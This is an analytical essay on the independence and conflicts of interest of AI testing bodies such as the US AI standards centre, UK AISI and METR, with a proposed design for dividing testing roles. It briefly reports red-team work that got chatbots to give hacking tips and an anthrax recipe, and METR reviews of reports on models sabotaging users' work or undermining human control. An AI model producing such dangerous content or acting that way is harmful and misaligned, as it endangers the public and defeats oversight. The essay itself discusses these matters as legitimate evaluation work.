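Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, took over the US centre on Monday 20 April 2026 and was out by Thursday. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) summarises a Washington Post report in which anonymous sources said that White House officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic, and that some senior White House figures had not heard about his selection in advance. Anthropic was in a bitter dispute with the administration. It had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the defence secretary had declared it a supply-chain risk.

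The Commerce Department's account was milder. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department chose Chris Fall as director instead while Burns was still going through onboarding. An official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. The official gave no reason for the change, so this account does not contradict the Post's. The Post's explanation is more plausible, because a department that just preferred Fall would normally have decided that before Burns started work.

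A background in the industry evidently did not disqualify someone, since Paul Christiano, who once led work on model alignment at OpenAI, stayed on as the centre's head of AI safety. If officials had worried only about a conflict of interest, they could have kept Burns away from Anthropic's models instead of removing him, but neither account mentions such an offer. His removal may have created a different conflict, because the remaining staff now know that someone can lose a job over a link with Anthropic. That gives them a reason to be hard on its models, or at least to avoid defending them.

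Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during President Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary, but the department had not said so in April when it introduced him as "the next Director." Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, later asked why the White House had "ousted" both men. But Khanna's letter also says Fall resigned, and neither Axios nor MeriTalk reported that anyone had forced him out.

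Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took charge of the centre as well. The department expected to announce a permanent head within weeks but had not done so more than three months later.

### Shares, salaries and the next job

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said that Burns had given up valuable Anthropic stock to take the job. In Britain, Ian Hogarth, an investor who co-founded UK AISI and now chairs it, backed Anthropic early and sold his stake after joining the institute. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and might soon be worth $900 billion. Hogarth called the sale "expensive". With that much money at stake, it would have been unreasonable to rely on his good character alone.

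Selling shares removes the conflict of interest that is easiest to measure, but staff may still have friends among their former colleagues and the prospect of working with them again. Apart from senior leaders, UK AISI's staff earn at most £145,000 a year, and many turned down multimillion-dollar offers from AI companies. Some describe the job as a "tour of duty", which is public-spirited but suggests that they expect to leave, and the companies they test are among their most likely future employers.

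UK AISI still needs people who know how frontier models work, especially because companies do not tell it how they train them. But these people don't all have to come from the industry, and the institute also draws staff from universities and intelligence agencies. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, went there after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. His team recently took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. Recruits from AI companies probably matter most on subjects with little published research, such as how a company's internal safeguards work. An institute could use their knowledge without letting them decide what to report about a former employer.

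### What $10 million buys

Congress gives the US centre $10 million a year. A $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, brings the centre's total for 2026 to about $15 million, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. UK AISI has £66 million (about $88 million), nearly six times as much, and about 100 staff, more than three times as many as the American centre.

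Running a test can cost much less than employing people who can design one. In the simulated network attack that both institutes used on the Chinese model Kimi K3, a model may use up to 100 million tokens, or fragments of text, in each attempt. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, ten attempts at that limit would cost $10,000. A tester at the top of UK AISI's ordinary pay scale costs nearly twenty times that each year. If the US centre employed 30 people at $200,000 each, they would cost $6 million of its $10 million, leaving $4 million for everything else, including servers and biologists.

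In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a former State Department official estimates that a robust centre that also regularly tested Chinese models would need $60 million a year. A bill that the House science committee advanced in June would authorise $20 million, because a procedural rule kept members from proposing more. A separate draft bill would authorise $100 million.

A shortage of money can make a tester less independent even if no company pays it. A small staff has to rely more on developers' own experts and test results. The centre also needs allies to defend its budget. One is OpenAI, which asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, ABC News reported. That gives the centre a reason to stay on good terms with a company whose models it tests, though OpenAI may simply want a competent tester.

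In April, members of Congress asked for more money to help NIST and the centre support American innovation and competitiveness (*House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*, 2026). They also praised NIST's impartiality. These two arguments would conflict if the centre found something that would embarrass an American company.

### One newspaper report behind the publication halt

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews. According to Gizmodo's summary, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the pause was to last while the government carried out President Trump's executive order of 2 June. The Journal cited several unnamed sources, according to Hsiao (2026) in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*.

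Later accounts add little evidence. A letter of 26 June from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cites the Journal, and Khanna's letter of 13 August cites the Journal and Transformer. None of these accounts quotes a written order. Most of them lead back to one article, so someone who reads several might overestimate how many people have confirmed the story.

The wording also became stronger as the story spread. The Journal reported a "pause", Transformer described a stop, and Khanna wrote that someone had "blocked" the reports. A short pause while officials write new rules would be fairly ordinary, but an indefinite one gives the White House control over what the public learns about American models.

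Some secrecy may be justified, because publishing details of a new model's hacking abilities could help attackers. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, accepted the order's security aims but asked the White House to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible", because other researchers build on it. Budd raised the matter in June, although the Associated Press dates Congress's questions to August.

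Khanna asked the Commerce Department to justify the changes of director, the removal of its web page about testing agreements and the halt to publication. He gave it until 1 September to answer.

### Reports on Chinese models continued

Five weeks after the Journal's article, CAISI (2026), as the centre was then called, released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. On 23 July CAISI (2026) released its joint assessment with UK AISI of Kimi K3. It later released an assessment of GLM-5.3, another Z.ai model. NIST's list of the centre's publications also includes its recent guidance on incidents and on measuring uplift, but it has no report since June mainly about an American model.

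The Associated Press was therefore too sweeping when it reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The centre still published guidance and assessments of individual models, though the published assessments covered only Chinese models.

This pattern began before the reported halt. The last assessment of an American model on NIST's list is one of the 2024 joint tests with UK AISI. The list is consistent with the Journal's report but cannot confirm it, because it would look much the same if nobody had ordered a halt.

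The centre also continued to publish some American results as comparisons. Its GLM-5.2 report includes hacking test scores for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Publishing these scores was a strange exception if the halt was meant to keep such abilities secret. The text of the Kimi K3 assessment, released six days later, gives averages for the leading American models without naming them.

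The centre has stopped reporting whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points or censor answers. President Trump's AI Action Plan of 2025 told it to publish such evaluations "as appropriate". Earlier reports included them, but the GLM-5.2 report doesn't, and Khanna complained that such results were no longer appearing. A wish to make American models look good cannot explain the omission, since those findings reflected badly on their Chinese rivals. The centre may have lacked the staff for these tests, or officials may not have wanted to annoy Beijing.

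Political control can also delay a report that suits the government. The former State Department official who wrote in Just Security recalls that the centre tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but that the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months because its leaders could not decide what to do. The official wants tougher action against Chinese AI, but was in government at the time. If the account is right, the centre did not control its own publications even before the White House took an interest in them.

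### Grading foreign rivals

The US centre is supposed to help secure American dominance of international AI standards, and it also grades foreign models. A poor grade for a Chinese model helps the centre pursue that dominance. After the Kimi K3 assessment, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick posted that it showed the United States was still ahead. The Just Security article proposes using test results to decide which Chinese models American firms may host. Under that proposal, the centre's grades could keep competitors off the market.

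A biased tester could handicap a foreign model by running it badly. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes several precautions against this. The centre downloaded the model, ran it on its own servers with Z.ai's recommended settings and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that nothing had gone wrong. It also used Z.ai's own prompt for mathematics problems, without which the model would have scored 5 to 10 per cent lower.

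The choice of tests is harder to judge. The table gives scores out of 100 for four of them.

| Test | Can outsiders see the tasks? | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | Yes | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | Yes | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | No | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
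| Attacking the software that runs web pages (ExploitBench) | Yes | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |

GLM-5.2 is 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public software test and 36 points behind on PortBench, the centre's private one. The model may have seen answers to the public test during training, which is a good reason to keep a test private. But the centre could have designed PortBench, knowingly or not, around tasks that American models do well. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right. Z.ai places its model's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, while the centre found it well below the older Opus 4.6, again on a private test.

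GLM-5.2 is also far behind on ExploitBench, which supports the centre's view because researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built that test. Anyone can download GLM-5.2 and repeat its part of the comparison, but outsiders cannot repeat the tests of the American models, because the companies gave the centre versions with some safeguards switched off. Small gaps also deserve little weight, since GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench in its own report and 24 per cent in the Kimi K3 assessment.

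The centre tested the American models' abilities without their filters and other system-level safeguards, and tested their safety with those safeguards on. GLM-5.2 had no such filters in either test, because someone who downloads it would not get any. Each choice is sensible by itself, but together they credit American companies with the ability of one version and the safety of another, and no customer can buy a product that has both. Z.ai's own online service might have extra safeguards, but the centre did not test it.

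Despite these problems, the findings don't look like propaganda. The centre called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open model at the time of its release, and none of the publicly known attacks for hijacking AI agents worked on it. But the model didn't refuse any of ten tasks that involved building cyberattacks, and it answered more sensitive biology questions than American models did.

The centre also published evidence that China was catching up, which it would have had little reason to do if it only wanted to advertise American dominance. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched an American model from the previous December, a gap of about six months.

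Another advantage of the Kimi K3 result is that UK AISI, which has no duty to promote American standards, helped produce it. The two institutes called the work preliminary and said they had estimated the model's overall hacking ability from a single test of 41 tasks. They also reported that the model completed the 32-step simulated attack in one of ten attempts. Lutnick correctly concluded that America was ahead, but the assessment also showed that a model anyone would soon be able to download could break into a small, poorly defended network.

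### Does closeness to the president help?

Reuters reported that, under the plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House in October, they would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. According to a senior Commerce official, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre six months earlier. That was around the time of Burns's removal, so the White House may have wanted a say after Burns's appointment surprised some of its senior staff.

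The informal reporting that two former officials described to the Associated Press may be part of the same plan or a separate arrangement. Outsiders would find it harder to check than an official transfer, because no document has to state who can change a report or stop its publication.

Some people think the centre would gain influence, and perhaps money, by moving closer to the president. Its independence does the public little good if officials ignore its findings, and its experience in June suggests that it lacks influence now. It appears to have tested one of Anthropic's new models days before the government forced the company's new models offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on the technical findings. But Transformer concluded that the centre's work had little effect on the decision, which came out of a struggle between cabinet members, White House staff and business leaders.

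But influence that depends on access to particular people can disappear quickly. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Susie Wiles, then chief of staff, had become involved in AI policy while two of the president's AI advisers had left or were leaving. By the time The Information published *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*, Wiles had also left. In October President Trump gave the job of coordinating AI policy to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

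Even members of Congress may struggle to find out who is in charge. In August the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) published a letter from senators about access to advanced models. The senators had addressed it to six senior officials at three departments and the White House, none of whom worked at the centre.

Prominence would not guarantee the centre more money either, because Congress sets its budget. The White House could ask for more, but the House of Representatives' limit of $20 million would still be far below UK AISI's funding.

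### UK AISI's ministry and its private results

UK AISI is close to its government too. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also tries to attract AI investment to Britain. In July 2025 that department signed an agreement with OpenAI on investment, using AI in public services and sharing technical information with the institute. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister on AI. Adam Beaumont, its interim director when The New York Times visited in May 2026, used to be a senior AI official at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency.

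These links give the institute the influence that the US centre lacks. Its closeness to the head of government has not stopped it from publishing unwelcome findings about individual companies, such as those in its report on GPT-6 Astra. But the institute has no legal guarantee of independence, and a minister could restrict its publications without a new law.

The British government has publicly steered the institute's work. When ministers replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025, they announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The American government did something similar that June, when Lutnick said of the centre's new name that censorship and regulation had been "used under the guise of national security". Governments are entitled to set priorities for the bodies they fund, but these changes limit what the institutes can find, so a lack of reports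 about biased models from either one is little evidence of whether the models are biased.

UK AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies, according to The New York Times. While a reporter watched, its staff got a chatbot to produce a recipe for making anthrax, and the newspaper agreed not to name the system for safety reasons. Secrecy is easier to justify before a company fixes a dangerous weakness than after. Outsiders have no list of withheld reports, so they cannot judge whether the institute eventually publishes most of them.

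The British institute has also chosen models unevenly. According to the Just Security article, it published work only on American systems until 2026, and Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to receive its own assessment. This probably reflects the institute's agreements with American developers more than any bias, since those companies make most of the leading models. Still, for years the British institute mainly published faults in American models, while the American centre mainly published faults in Chinese ones.

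### Has anyone altered a finding?

Nobody has documented a case in which an official or a company changed a finding by either institute. The Associated Press reported critics' fears that this might happen at the US centre, but gave no example. The documented or reported interference in the United States concerns who runs the centre, when it publishes and which models the public hears about.

Officials would find it hard to alter a finding without anyone else at the centre noticing, because several people normally work on a test and keep records of it. They would also be taking a serious risk. Withholding a report is much easier, and they can defend it as a security measure. The lack of documented alterations is therefore mildly reassuring about the centre's published reports, but not about its tests of American models, because almost none of those results are public.

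## Which safeguards reduce the conflict, and what do they cost?

Withheld reports, lenient tests and sudden dismissals have different causes, so no single safeguard prevents them all. A minister can still suppress a laboratory's reports even if the laboratory is barred from selling advice, and giving its director a fixed term does not remove the incentive to please clients.

### Separate teams, waiting periods and bans on advice

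Internal separation means keeping a body's testers and advisers in different teams, under different managers. It reduces self-review, because the people who suggested Heron's conversation filter would not run the second test. It costs little in a large body, but it doesn't change the body's income or its wish for access. The Indian rating agencies kept their consulting in separate subsidiaries and still rated consulting clients too generously.

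A stronger version also limits which staff can see which information. The non-profit METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted within the organisation. The rules cover unreleased models, funding and relations with AI companies. METR mainly wants to prevent leaks, but such barriers could also keep a tester from learning that a colleague is negotiating with the company for access. They also slow the exchange of lessons between testers and advisers, which is the main reason for having both in one body.

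A waiting period keeps testers away from a former or future employer for a set time. An American accounting firm, for example, may not audit a company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit for the firm within the past year. Researchers disagree about how much audits suffer when auditors join their clients, so the benefit is uncertain. The drawbacks are clearer. A one-year ban on returning to the industry would make jobs at UK AISI harder to accept, and paying people during that year could cost up to £145,000 each at its current salaries. Keeping recruits off their former employer's models for two years would cost much less, as long as the body has other models for them to test.

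Banning testers from advising clients stops them from profiting from advice and from having to test their own repairs. The evidence from accounting is encouraging but mixed. A complete ban would also have stopped UK AISI from helping OpenAI fix GPT-5. A narrower rule would let testers describe a fault in full but not design the repair or charge extra for help. Gujarat's pollution auditors became much more accurate while continuing to give advice.

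### Who chooses, who pays and who repeats the test

If someone other than the client assigns the assessor, the client can't threaten to take its business elsewhere. The Gujarat experiment is the best evidence for this, although it changed several rules at once. Assignment needs an office to run it and enough competent laboratories to choose from. It may also force a developer to show its most valuable secrets to a laboratory it distrusts. Letting each developer reject one assigned laboratory without giving a reason would ease that problem but not restore a free choice.

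Pooled fees address the same threat. Companies pay into a fund according to their size, and the fund pays the assessor the same amount whatever the result. The body that inspects American auditors gets its money from fees on listed companies and brokers, which cannot withhold payment after a harsh inspection. A pool works less well with few contributors. If six AI developers paid equal shares and one left the country, the fund would lose a sixth of its income, so the assessor might still worry about upsetting one of them.

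Having a second team repeat part of a test raises the chance that someone discovers a false pass or careless work. If a test costs $400,000, repeating a random fifth of it costs roughly $80,000. The second team also needs access to the model, which could then leak from one more place. The second team should have a different funder from the first, or both may have the same reason to be lenient.

### Publication, budgets, fixed terms and full separation

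Requiring testers to publish their reports helps guard against both political control and private loyalty to a company. The law could set a deadline of, say, 60 days after a model's release and allow omissions only for a short list of reasons. The drawbacks are that attackers may learn something useful and that companies may share less if sharing is voluntary. Even where secrecy is justified, a public institute could list the date and subject of each withheld report. This would have almost no drawbacks, and outsiders would know how much they were missing.

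A budget fixed for several years makes a body less dependent on this year's ministers and on companies that lobby for its funding. But legislators lose an easy way to discipline a body that wastes money.

Fixed terms protect directors from the kind of sudden removal that has happened at the US centre, but only if the law limits the grounds for dismissal and the government obeys it. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, although his term ran until 2029. A fixed term can also keep a poor director in office for years.

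Putting the roles in separate bodies removes the conflicts between them, but it is the most expensive safeguard because each body needs its own experts. It also doesn't supply missing knowledge, as Three Mile Island showed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends a partial separation for the classified American tests of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch errors. Under the proposal, research centres that the government funds but does not run would assess the evaluation standards, and federal agencies would keep the final decision. These centres take no money from developers and already have secure buildings and technical staff, so the extra cost should be manageable. But most of the suggested centres work for the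 Defense Department, which includes the National Security Agency, so they would be a better check on the agency's mistakes than on political pressure from above.

### What ISO/IEC 17065 and 17025 require

Two international standards already contain rules on impartiality. ISO/IEC 17065 covers bodies that certify products, and ISO/IEC 17025 covers testing laboratories. Accreditation bodies check organisations against these standards and list the kinds of certification or testing each organisation is competent to do.

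ISO/IEC 17065 is the stricter of the two on conflicts of interest. A certifier may not design, make or sell the products it certifies, and neither it nor any organisation it controls may offer consultancy to its clients. The certifier must keep checking for risks to its impartiality, including those from its owners, finances and staff. The person who decides on a certificate must not have taken part in the evaluation. Anyone who has advised on the product must wait, often for two years, before reviewing it or deciding on its certification.

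The standard also requires an outside check, usually a committee that no single interest dominates. If the certifier's managers ignore the committee's advice, it may take the matter to the authorities or the accreditation body. A separate company in the same group may sell consultancy, but the certifier's managers and decision-makers may not take part in that work. This restriction partly fills the gap that Article 31 of the EU AI Act leaves for sister companies.

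Under these rules, Heron's testers could not have certified the model after suggesting a filter, but ISO/IEC 17025 would probably have let them test it again. That standard requires laboratories to act impartially, look for risks to their impartiality and show how they reduce them, but it has no general ban on advising clients. Even a manufacturer's own laboratory can be accredited. This makes some sense because a laboratory reports a measurement and does not promise that a product is acceptable. But accreditation does not show that the laboratory behind an AI test report is independent.

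Much of ISO/IEC 17025 concerns competence. Laboratories must show that their methods work, estimate the uncertainty of their results and compare those results with other laboratories'. An organiser can send the same water sample to ten laboratories and see whose lead reading is wrong. Ten laboratories could also put the same 500 automated requests to Heron and expect similar failure rates. But if they invent their own attacks and only one laboratory gets past the safeguards, it is probably the best of the ten, and an accreditation body that treated agreement as a sign of competence would mark it down.

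In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, warned that discussion of auditing was more advanced than the science behind it. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and companies do not make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Accreditation could reasonably begin with record-keeping, data security and fixed automated tests, but extending it to whether a model is safe would give official approval to weak methods.

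### Which tests should governments run themselves?

Stein and colleagues divide an audit into developing the method, collecting evidence and judging it. To decide who should do each part, they suggest first asking how critical the audit is. An audit is critical if the possible harm is severe or uncertain, the information is sensitive, or the developer's claims are expensive to verify. The choice should rest on efficiency only when these concerns are small.

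The paper therefore gives public institutes the tests that involve national security or access to a model's inner workings. Government-appointed outside specialists could help. Private auditors could examine a company's management and most of its security, and run standard tests that need only the model's answers. The government would accredit these auditors, set quality standards and review their work. The table gives the paper's rough staffing estimates for one model, which were made in early 2024 and assume a future in which AI poses serious risks.

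| Work | Who should do it | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Checking how the company manages quality | Private auditors, under public review | 1–3 for 2–8 weeks |
| Testing the company's cybersecurity | Mostly private auditors, under public review | 2–5 for a month |
| Standard automated tests | Private auditors, under public review | 1–3 for a week |
| Expert attacks on the model | Public institute or specialists it appoints | 10–100 for a month |
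| Judging the evidence from model tests | Public institute for critical risks | 3–20 for a month |

Testers can now give much of this work to AI agents, so the higher figures may be overestimates. The ranking is more useful than the numbers because it shows that the work best suited to a public institute also needs the most people.

Stein and colleagues would fund the public institutes and outside auditors with a mix of public money and industry fees. This mix could protect the system if either source shrank, as long as companies could not choose which auditor their fees supported. The main weakness is that the most secret tests would stay with the public institutes, whose work outsiders find hardest to check. Appointed specialists would help if they could also report their disagreements.

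### Licensed verifiers and a national laboratory

Dean Ball, the former Trump administration adviser, proposed a system in 2025 that would rely more on private bodies, which the government would license to certify frontier developers. Developers could choose whether to join, and those that did would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. A California bill of the same year, SB 813, took a similar approach.

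Several verifiers could try different methods, and a good verifier could change its tests faster than a legislature could change a law. But developers would have a strong reason to choose whichever verifier granted legal protection most easily. The government could discourage false passes by threatening to withdraw a lenient verifier's licence. It would need skilled testers of its own to know when to do this, so licensing would reduce its need for experts without removing it. The government could also assign verifiers to developers, but that would weaken the competition that is supposed to produce better methods.

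Other proposals would strengthen public institutions. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a research centre that the Commerce Department would fund and an outside organisation would run. The centre could pay more than the civil service. New PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the pay cap that applies to most government workers, and senior researchers earn at least five times as much. A prototype would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. As a comparison for the full version, the proposal cites an existing centre with about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. Setting up such a centre has recently taken about 18 months.

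An expanded US centre would coordinate standards and oversee the laboratory, but the laboratory would still combine testing models with developing the methods behind international standards, working closely with industry and supporting American exports. Expanding the centre would do more to solve the shortage of money and staff than the conflict of interest. If Congress funded the centre, a rule barring its export advisers from seeing or editing test reports before publication would add little expense.

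### Who will audit the six American companies?

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company sets up controls on its models, an internal team checks that they work, and an "independent external auditor or evaluator" then assesses them. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

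In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, adds that the companies are to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start work before there are agreed standards to audit against. Stan notes that they have no deadline for finishing.

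The accord depends heavily on the companies themselves:

- Each company picks its own auditor, and presumably pays it unless the auditor refuses money.
- The companies will meet to establish standards and best practices, so the firms under audit will also help write the requirements.
- The auditor reports to the company's board committee. Published accounts of the accord mention no outside body that would inspect the auditors and no duty to publish their findings.
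- Those accounts mention no ban on selling advice to the same company.

Similarly, a committee of a company's board normally chooses its financial auditor. But the Sarbanes-Oxley Act limits the consulting these auditors can do and subjects them to outside inspection. The accord creates no legal duties, though President Trump called it morally binding.

Anthropic has already chosen several evaluators, and its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Under Anthropic's test, evaluators should not own its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture can probably pass, because no single AI company provides much of its revenue. But in December 2025 Anthropic and Accenture launched a joint business group and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. Accenture therefore has a commercial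 reason to want customers to trust Anthropic's models. A better test would also cover whether the evaluator gains when the company does well.

### METR's funding and its reviews of Anthropic

METR says it prototyped the idea that developers should strengthen their safeguards as tests show their models becoming more capable. Many companies have since adopted policies based on that idea, and METR now helps judge the risks those policies are meant to control.

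METR takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations made by frontier companies' employees or at their direction. It is funded mainly by foundations and individuals. UK AISI also funds it, and it earns a small part of its income by helping the EU AI Office, so it would be poorly placed to judge either body. It does accept a great deal of free use of companies' models. Its rule on donations used to be looser. In an undated post, its founder Beth Barnes was open to gifts from company employees other than senior decision-makers, as long as they made up less than half of METR's funding. She acknowledged that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

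METR's 2026 reviews show good practice but also heavy dependence on access. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work. Anthropic then revised the report, and METR published reviews of both versions with an explanation of how the reviews differed. In May, METR (2026) also published original and updated reviews of a report on automated research. Readers could therefore see what METR thought before the changes, which they usually cannot do when a tester privately helps fix a problem.

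For the second of these reviews, METR received a draft of an internal Anthropic review, answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages missing from the public report, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. It needed Anthropic's cooperation to get any of this. Working with several companies reduces that dependence a little. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so losing one company would not have ended the project.

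Anthropic could have vetoed the review that METR published on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose this in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and report that the company made no redactions and changed none of their conclusions. They made only minor changes to wording, clarity and methodology after feedback from Anthropic. But they had only Anthropic's internal report to work from, so the company decided what evidence they saw. If Anthropic had used its veto, outsiders might not have heard about the review.

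Newer terms give METR more freedom. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices with access similar to an employee's, and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. The company can still require METR to remove certain sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

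In November Anthropic used a right of this kind extensively. METR had spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and conducting about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic reasonably wanted to remove details that could help other developers move faster, but the redactions leave the public to trust METR's judgement instead of checking it.

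METR had negotiated the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is a useful example for public institutes because it protects secrets without letting a company present a redacted report as complete.

Access to private documents clearly improved the work. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the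 risk of catastrophe was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which an auditor with only the public report would have had little basis for saying.

Critics still doubt METR's independence. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that the research centre where it works also hosts some of those employees. Accountants with comparable personal ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Others suspect the opposite bias. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports attacks on evaluators for their links to effective altruism, a movement whose members often see advanced AI as a grave danger.

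METR's public disagreements with Anthropic are some evidence that it does not simply please the company, but the objection about METR's lack of authority remains. If Anthropic withdrew its access after a harsh report, METR could publicise the decision but not reverse it. A law guaranteeing access for qualified evaluators would fix this and also allow someone other than Anthropic to choose them.

### How could a country with 30 testers divide the roles?

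Suppose a small country has 30 people qualified to test advanced AI and splits them equally among three bodies, for standards, testing and advice. By the lowest estimate from Stein and colleagues, expert attacks on one model need ten people for a month, and judging the evidence needs three more. The testing body, with ten people, would be at least three short.

A partial separation would work better:

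| Body | Qualified testers | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Testing institute | 22 | Drafts test methods, tests models and advises on repairs |
| Standards office | 4 | Approves the methods, sets the limits and publishes general guidance |
| Checking unit at a university | 4 | Repeats a fifth of each test and tries new attacks |

The institute has to draft the tests because the standards office is too small to invent them for hacking, biology and every other subject. But the standards office sets the permitted failure rate, so the institute cannot raise Heron's from 1 to 2 per cent after a bad result. An ordinary regulator collects fees from AI companies and divides the money among the three bodies under a five-year budget. The regulator needs lawyers and administrators more than testers.

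At the institute, ten people test Heron, three others judge the evidence and four advise its maker. The other five cover training, leave and new methods. The advisers take no part in the second test, or in any test of that company's models for two years, which still leaves 18 people who can test them. The institute should keep the same four advisers on all of a company's models, because using a new group for each of three models would leave only ten eligible testers.

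The checking unit needs about two months of one person's time to repeat a fifth of the expert attacks on a model. With eight models a year, this takes 16 of its four members' 48 months, before subtracting holidays. They can spend much of the rest on attacks that the institute has not thought of. The unit publishes its results separately. Every report lists any redactions and states whether the conclusions depend on the missing material.

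This design makes testing somewhat slower. If two models arrived in the same month, a single body of 30 people could assign 13 to each. The institute would have only nine people left after staffing the first test, so the second model would have to wait about a month unless a foreign institute could test it. The country would also struggle to get models before release, because large foreign developers could do without its market. The government could make early access a condition of its contracts and test other models after release.

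Testing and advice would stay under one director. A fixed term and legal protection from dismissal would help the director resist pressure from ministers, but would not counter a wish to stay on good terms with companies. With 15 more testers, the country could move the advisers into a separate body, and the institute could still test two models at once.
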